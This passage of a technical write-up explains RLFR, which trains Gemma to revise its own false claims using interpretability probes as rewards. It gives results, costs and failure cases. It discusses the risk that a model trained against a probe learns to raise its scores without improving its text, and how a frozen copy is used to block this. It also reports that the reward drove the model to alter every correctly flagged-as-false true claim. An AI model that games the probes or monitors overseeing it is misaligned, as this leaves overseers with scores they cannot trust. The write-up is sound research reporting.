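3. *Revise.* A separate prompt gives the model the question, the answer so far and the flagged claim. It tells the model that a student wrote the answer and that a grader thinks the claim may be false. The model must maintain, retract or correct the claim in a short continuation. Here it chose to correct, and wrote that Valiant had published his main work of that period in research papers.
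4. *Grade.* One probe estimates the probability that a correction is right and adds no new error. A different probe grades retractions, which only have to withdraw the specific thing that was wrong.

The program then inserts the revision directly after the false claim, and the model continues from there. The reader sees the mistake, followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that". The program made about six such insertions per answer.

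To train the probes, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, use web search to check about five million claims from Gemma's answers. Gemini then graded about 660,000 of Gemma's revisions. The probe that scores claims reached an AUROC of 0.94 on separate validation data.

The grades also show that, before training, Gemma was much better at withdrawing false claims than at replacing them with true ones. It tried to correct 48% of its unsupported claims, but only 15% of the graded corrections succeeded. It retracted 13% of the claims, and 69% of those retractions were right.

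### Probe scores as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Here Gemma wrote 32 revisions for each flagged claim. Let $P_c$ be the estimated probability that a correction succeeds and $P_r$ the probability that a retraction does. The rewards are

$$R_{\text{correct}} = \mathrm{clip}(P_c), \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,\mathrm{clip}(P_r - \lambda)$$

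where clip keeps its value between 0.1 and 0.95. The factor 0.65 makes a good correction worth more than a good retraction. The penalty $\lambda$ rises when the model retracts more than 40% of the time and falls when it retracts less, which keeps the model from settling for retractions because they are easier.

If $P_c = 0.8$, the correction receives a reward of 0.8. A retraction with $P_r = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ receives 0.52. If the average reward across the 32 revisions is 0.4, training makes both more likely, but the correction more so.

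The original Gemma model also checks every revision. A revision receives a reward of −0.2 if it is gibberish, and zero if it is too vague or gives away the set-up by mentioning "the student". Maintaining the claim also receives zero reward, whether the claim is true or false.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the revisions written by the model in training. If the probes read the activations of the model in training, that model could raise its scores by changing its activations without improving the text. With a frozen copy, it can only raise its scores by changing the text. The forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the general worry that a model trained against a probe will learn to score well on it, which would make the probe less useful for monitoring.

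After training, the same probes select revisions. The model writes $N$ candidates, and the program takes a majority vote on whether to maintain, retract or correct. Among the candidates with the winning action, the program keeps the one with the highest probe score. In the test, the selected revisions resolved about 55% of the errors whether the probes read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's, so a user doesn't need to keep the frozen copy in memory.

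### Where the 58% comes from

The test had 999 questions about people, medicine, law and academic citations, each with an instruction to give as many specific details as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro again extracted and checked the claims. These are averages over three training runs, with 32 candidates per revision:

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | 100% |
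| Trained Gemma, without revisions in the text | 15.8 | 90% |
| Trained Gemma, with revisions in the text | 9.6 | 55% |
| After subtracting errors fixed or retracted | 6.5 | 37% |
| After adding correct claims that the model altered | 7.4 | 42% |

Therefore, 10 points of the reduction come from training, 35 from placing revisions in the text, and about 13 from the revisions' net effect on the flagged claims.

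The 10 points are a side effect, because the rewards covered only the revisions, not the answers themselves. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so the 10 points didn't come from saying less.

Revisions in the text may prevent later errors by stopping the model from building on a mistake, and a text full of corrections may also make the model more careful. The quality of the revisions seems to matter less than one might expect. The original Gemma's revisions resolved only about 21% of the errors that the probes caught, but placing them in the text still reduced unsupported claims by about 26 points. Prasad and colleagues did not run a control that inserts a fixed sentence of doubt after each flagged claim, which would show how much of the 35 points comes from the interruption alone.

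With revisions included in the text, answers averaged 59.1 claims, about 7% fewer than the original model's. The number of claims that Gemini did not mark as unsupported rose from about 46 to 49.5. Some of these may be statements in the revisions themselves, and some are claims that Gemini could not settle, but the reduction in unsupported claims clearly did not come from cutting the answers short.

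### Missed errors and altered truths

The probes caught 56% of the 9.6 errors in the text. The model fixed 22% of the errors caught and correctly retracted 36%, so it resolved 58% of them (the match with the headline figure is a coincidence). Overall, it resolved

$$0.56 \times 0.58 \approx 0.32$$

or about a third of the errors. Per answer, that is 3.1 errors resolved, 2.3 caught but handled badly, and 4.2 missed.

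The net contribution of 13 points is much smaller than a third, mainly because the two figures have different denominators. The 3.1 resolved errors are 32% of the 9.6 in the revised text but only 18% of the 17.5 in the original model's answers. False alarms account for the remaining five points. The probes wrongly flagged 0.9 correct claims per answer, and the calculation counts each one that the model altered as a new error:

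$$\frac{3.1 - 0.9}{17.5} \approx 0.13$$

In all three runs, the trained model altered every correct claim that the probes had wrongly flagged. The original Gemma left 37% of such claims unchanged when it wrote a single revision. The reward explains the difference, because maintaining a claim always scored zero, while almost any readable, specific correction scored at least 0.1.

In one of these false alarms, an answer about contract law used an invented example of a sculptor named Moreau who refuses to finish a statue. The model interrupted to point out that no known sculptor of that name had made such a statue, which was true but irrelevant.

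With this probe and these answers, the trade was still a good one, at more than three errors resolved for every correct claim altered. The false alarm rate was below 2%, if claims that Gemini could not settle count as correct. But the break-even formula for revision gives a limit of

$$\frac{0.32}{0.32 + 0.018} \approx 95\%$$

If the rates stayed the same for a model that got more than 95% of its claims right, the revisions would alter correct claims more often than they resolved wrong ones. They could still help by preventing later errors.

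Rewarding the model for leaving correct claims alone would be an obvious improvement. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) trains a model to repair flagged answers about satellite images. Its training includes a reward for preserving answers, and the paper reports that revision seldom made answers worse.

### Training did more than selection

The next table breaks down the reduction for versions of the system with some parts removed. The figures are percentage points of the original model's unsupported claims, mostly calculated from the paper's appendix.

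| Version | Better first answers | Revisions in the text | Net repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma, one revision | – | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Gemma fine-tuned on examples | −1 | 33 | 8 | 39 |
| RLFR, one revision, kept out of the text | 10 | – | 21 | 31 |
| RLFR, one revision | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| RLFR, best of 32 | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

Sampling 32 candidates per revision instead of one improved the total by only about a point. At 180 tokens per revision, the average in training, best-of-32 generates about 35,000 tokens of revisions per answer, compared with about 1,100 for one candidate per revision. For most uses, a single candidate seems better.

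Selection helped the original Gemma more. With one revision per error and nothing inserted into the text, it resolved 17% of the errors caught. When the probes' scores were used to choose among 256 candidates, it resolved 34%. When Gemma graded the same candidates itself on a scale of 1 to 10, it resolved 22%. The paper's main text puts the probes' lead over self-grading at "nearly 15 percentage points", but the figures in its appendix give 12.6.

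The trained model resolved 52% with a single revision, so training achieved far more than choosing among 256 untrained attempts.

Voting on the action also made the original Gemma less likely to leave wrongly flagged claims alone. The share it left alone fell from 37% to less than 1% as the number of candidates rose to 256, because Gemma often generated "maintain" but that action rarely won the vote. This is an example of the problem described in the theory section, where a majority vote strengthens a bias that every attempt shares.

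For the fine-tuning comparison, the researchers trained Gemma to imitate revisions from the probes' training data, apparently only the 176,500 or so successful ones, judging by the number of training steps. They evaluated only one fine-tuning run. RLFR trained on nearly 12 million newly written revisions. The result shows that imitating the available examples was not enough, but it doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the extra data.

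An earlier version of the project used Gemma's own grades as the reward instead of the probes' scores. The model then produced more unsupported claims than before. The researchers considered the experiment too expensive to repeat with the final method.

### What the probes save

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to grade every revision in the first 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,064, the price of one search for each of 9.8 million revisions. Grading them with probes cost $3,818 in computing time, about 90 times less. Goodfire's web summary of the study, *Features as Rewards*, puts the cost of the whole training run at roughly $2,500, which is less than the paper's figure for grading with probes alone.

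Neither figure includes the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded 660,000 revisions. At the same price and one search per request, this labelling would cost about $58,000. Including it reduces the saving on a single run from a factor of 90 to a factor of between five and six. The labels are paid for only once, though, so further runs with the same probes would be much cheaper.

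### Grading, derailment and a single model

Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and evaluated the results, using the same prompts and tools, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what Gemini accepts. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini.

One published example shows how lenient the grading could be. The model had invented a perfumer at the Brazilian company Natura. In its revision, it withdrew the name but added that Natura relies on teams rather than a single identifiable "nose". Gemini named a prominent in-house perfumer at the company in its notes, yet graded the correction as fully successful.

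Failed revisions can also add new errors. In three of 20 randomly chosen examples, the model cast doubt on whether something real existed. Two were US Supreme Court cases and the third was a well-known machine-learning algorithm. The original claims about them did contain errors, such as the wrong conference for the paper that introduced the algorithm. The 58% calculation doesn't count these revisions as improvements, and it counts the new doubt as an error only if Gemini separately lists it as one.

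In about 3% of answers, a revision of this kind disrupted the text that followed. One answer discussed *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case the user had asked about. The model corrected a detail in an early revision, but in a later one it said it had never heard of the case. From then on, it kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues expect a stronger model, trained on text that includes revisions, to avoid this, but they haven't tested it.

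They also tested whether training had harmed Gemma in other ways. Most scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by one point or less, though MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. When Gemini compared answers from the original and trained models, it preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time. But the answers in that comparison had no revisions, and nobody asked readers whether they would accept half a dozen interruptions in exchange for fewer errors. A product would probably need to remove the false claims and tidy the text.

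All of these results come from one 12-billion-parameter model, on prompts that pushed it to give details it often couldn't get right. More than a quarter of the original Gemma's claims were unsupported, so a stronger model would have less to gain.

### Similar experiments

No other group appears to have repeated the RLFR experiment, but several have used similar rewards. In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a system that answers questions from supplied documents. One part rewrites the question, another selects the evidence and a third writes the answer. The reward depends on how much the answer overlaps with a reference answer and on a risk score from a small classifier, which takes the strength of certain attention heads' outputs as input. As in RLFR, the classifier stays fixed during training.

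The share of answers with unsupported claims was lower than the strongest competing system's by 10.7 points on Qwen3-8B, 5.6 on Llama3-8B and 3.3 on Llama2-13B. These results are encouraging because they cover three models and come from an unrelated group. They support using internal signals as rewards, but they don't test self-revision because the system doesn't revise its answers.

A later Goodfire study concerns harmful answers instead of factual errors. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that, at the same level of usefulness, rewards from a frozen copy made a model less harmful than rewards from probes updated during training. The model trained with the frozen copy was also easier to monitor afterwards.

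Selecting by an internal signal doesn't always improve results. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a robotics experiment in which choosing among candidate actions by an internal score produced much higher scores but did not make the robot succeed more often.
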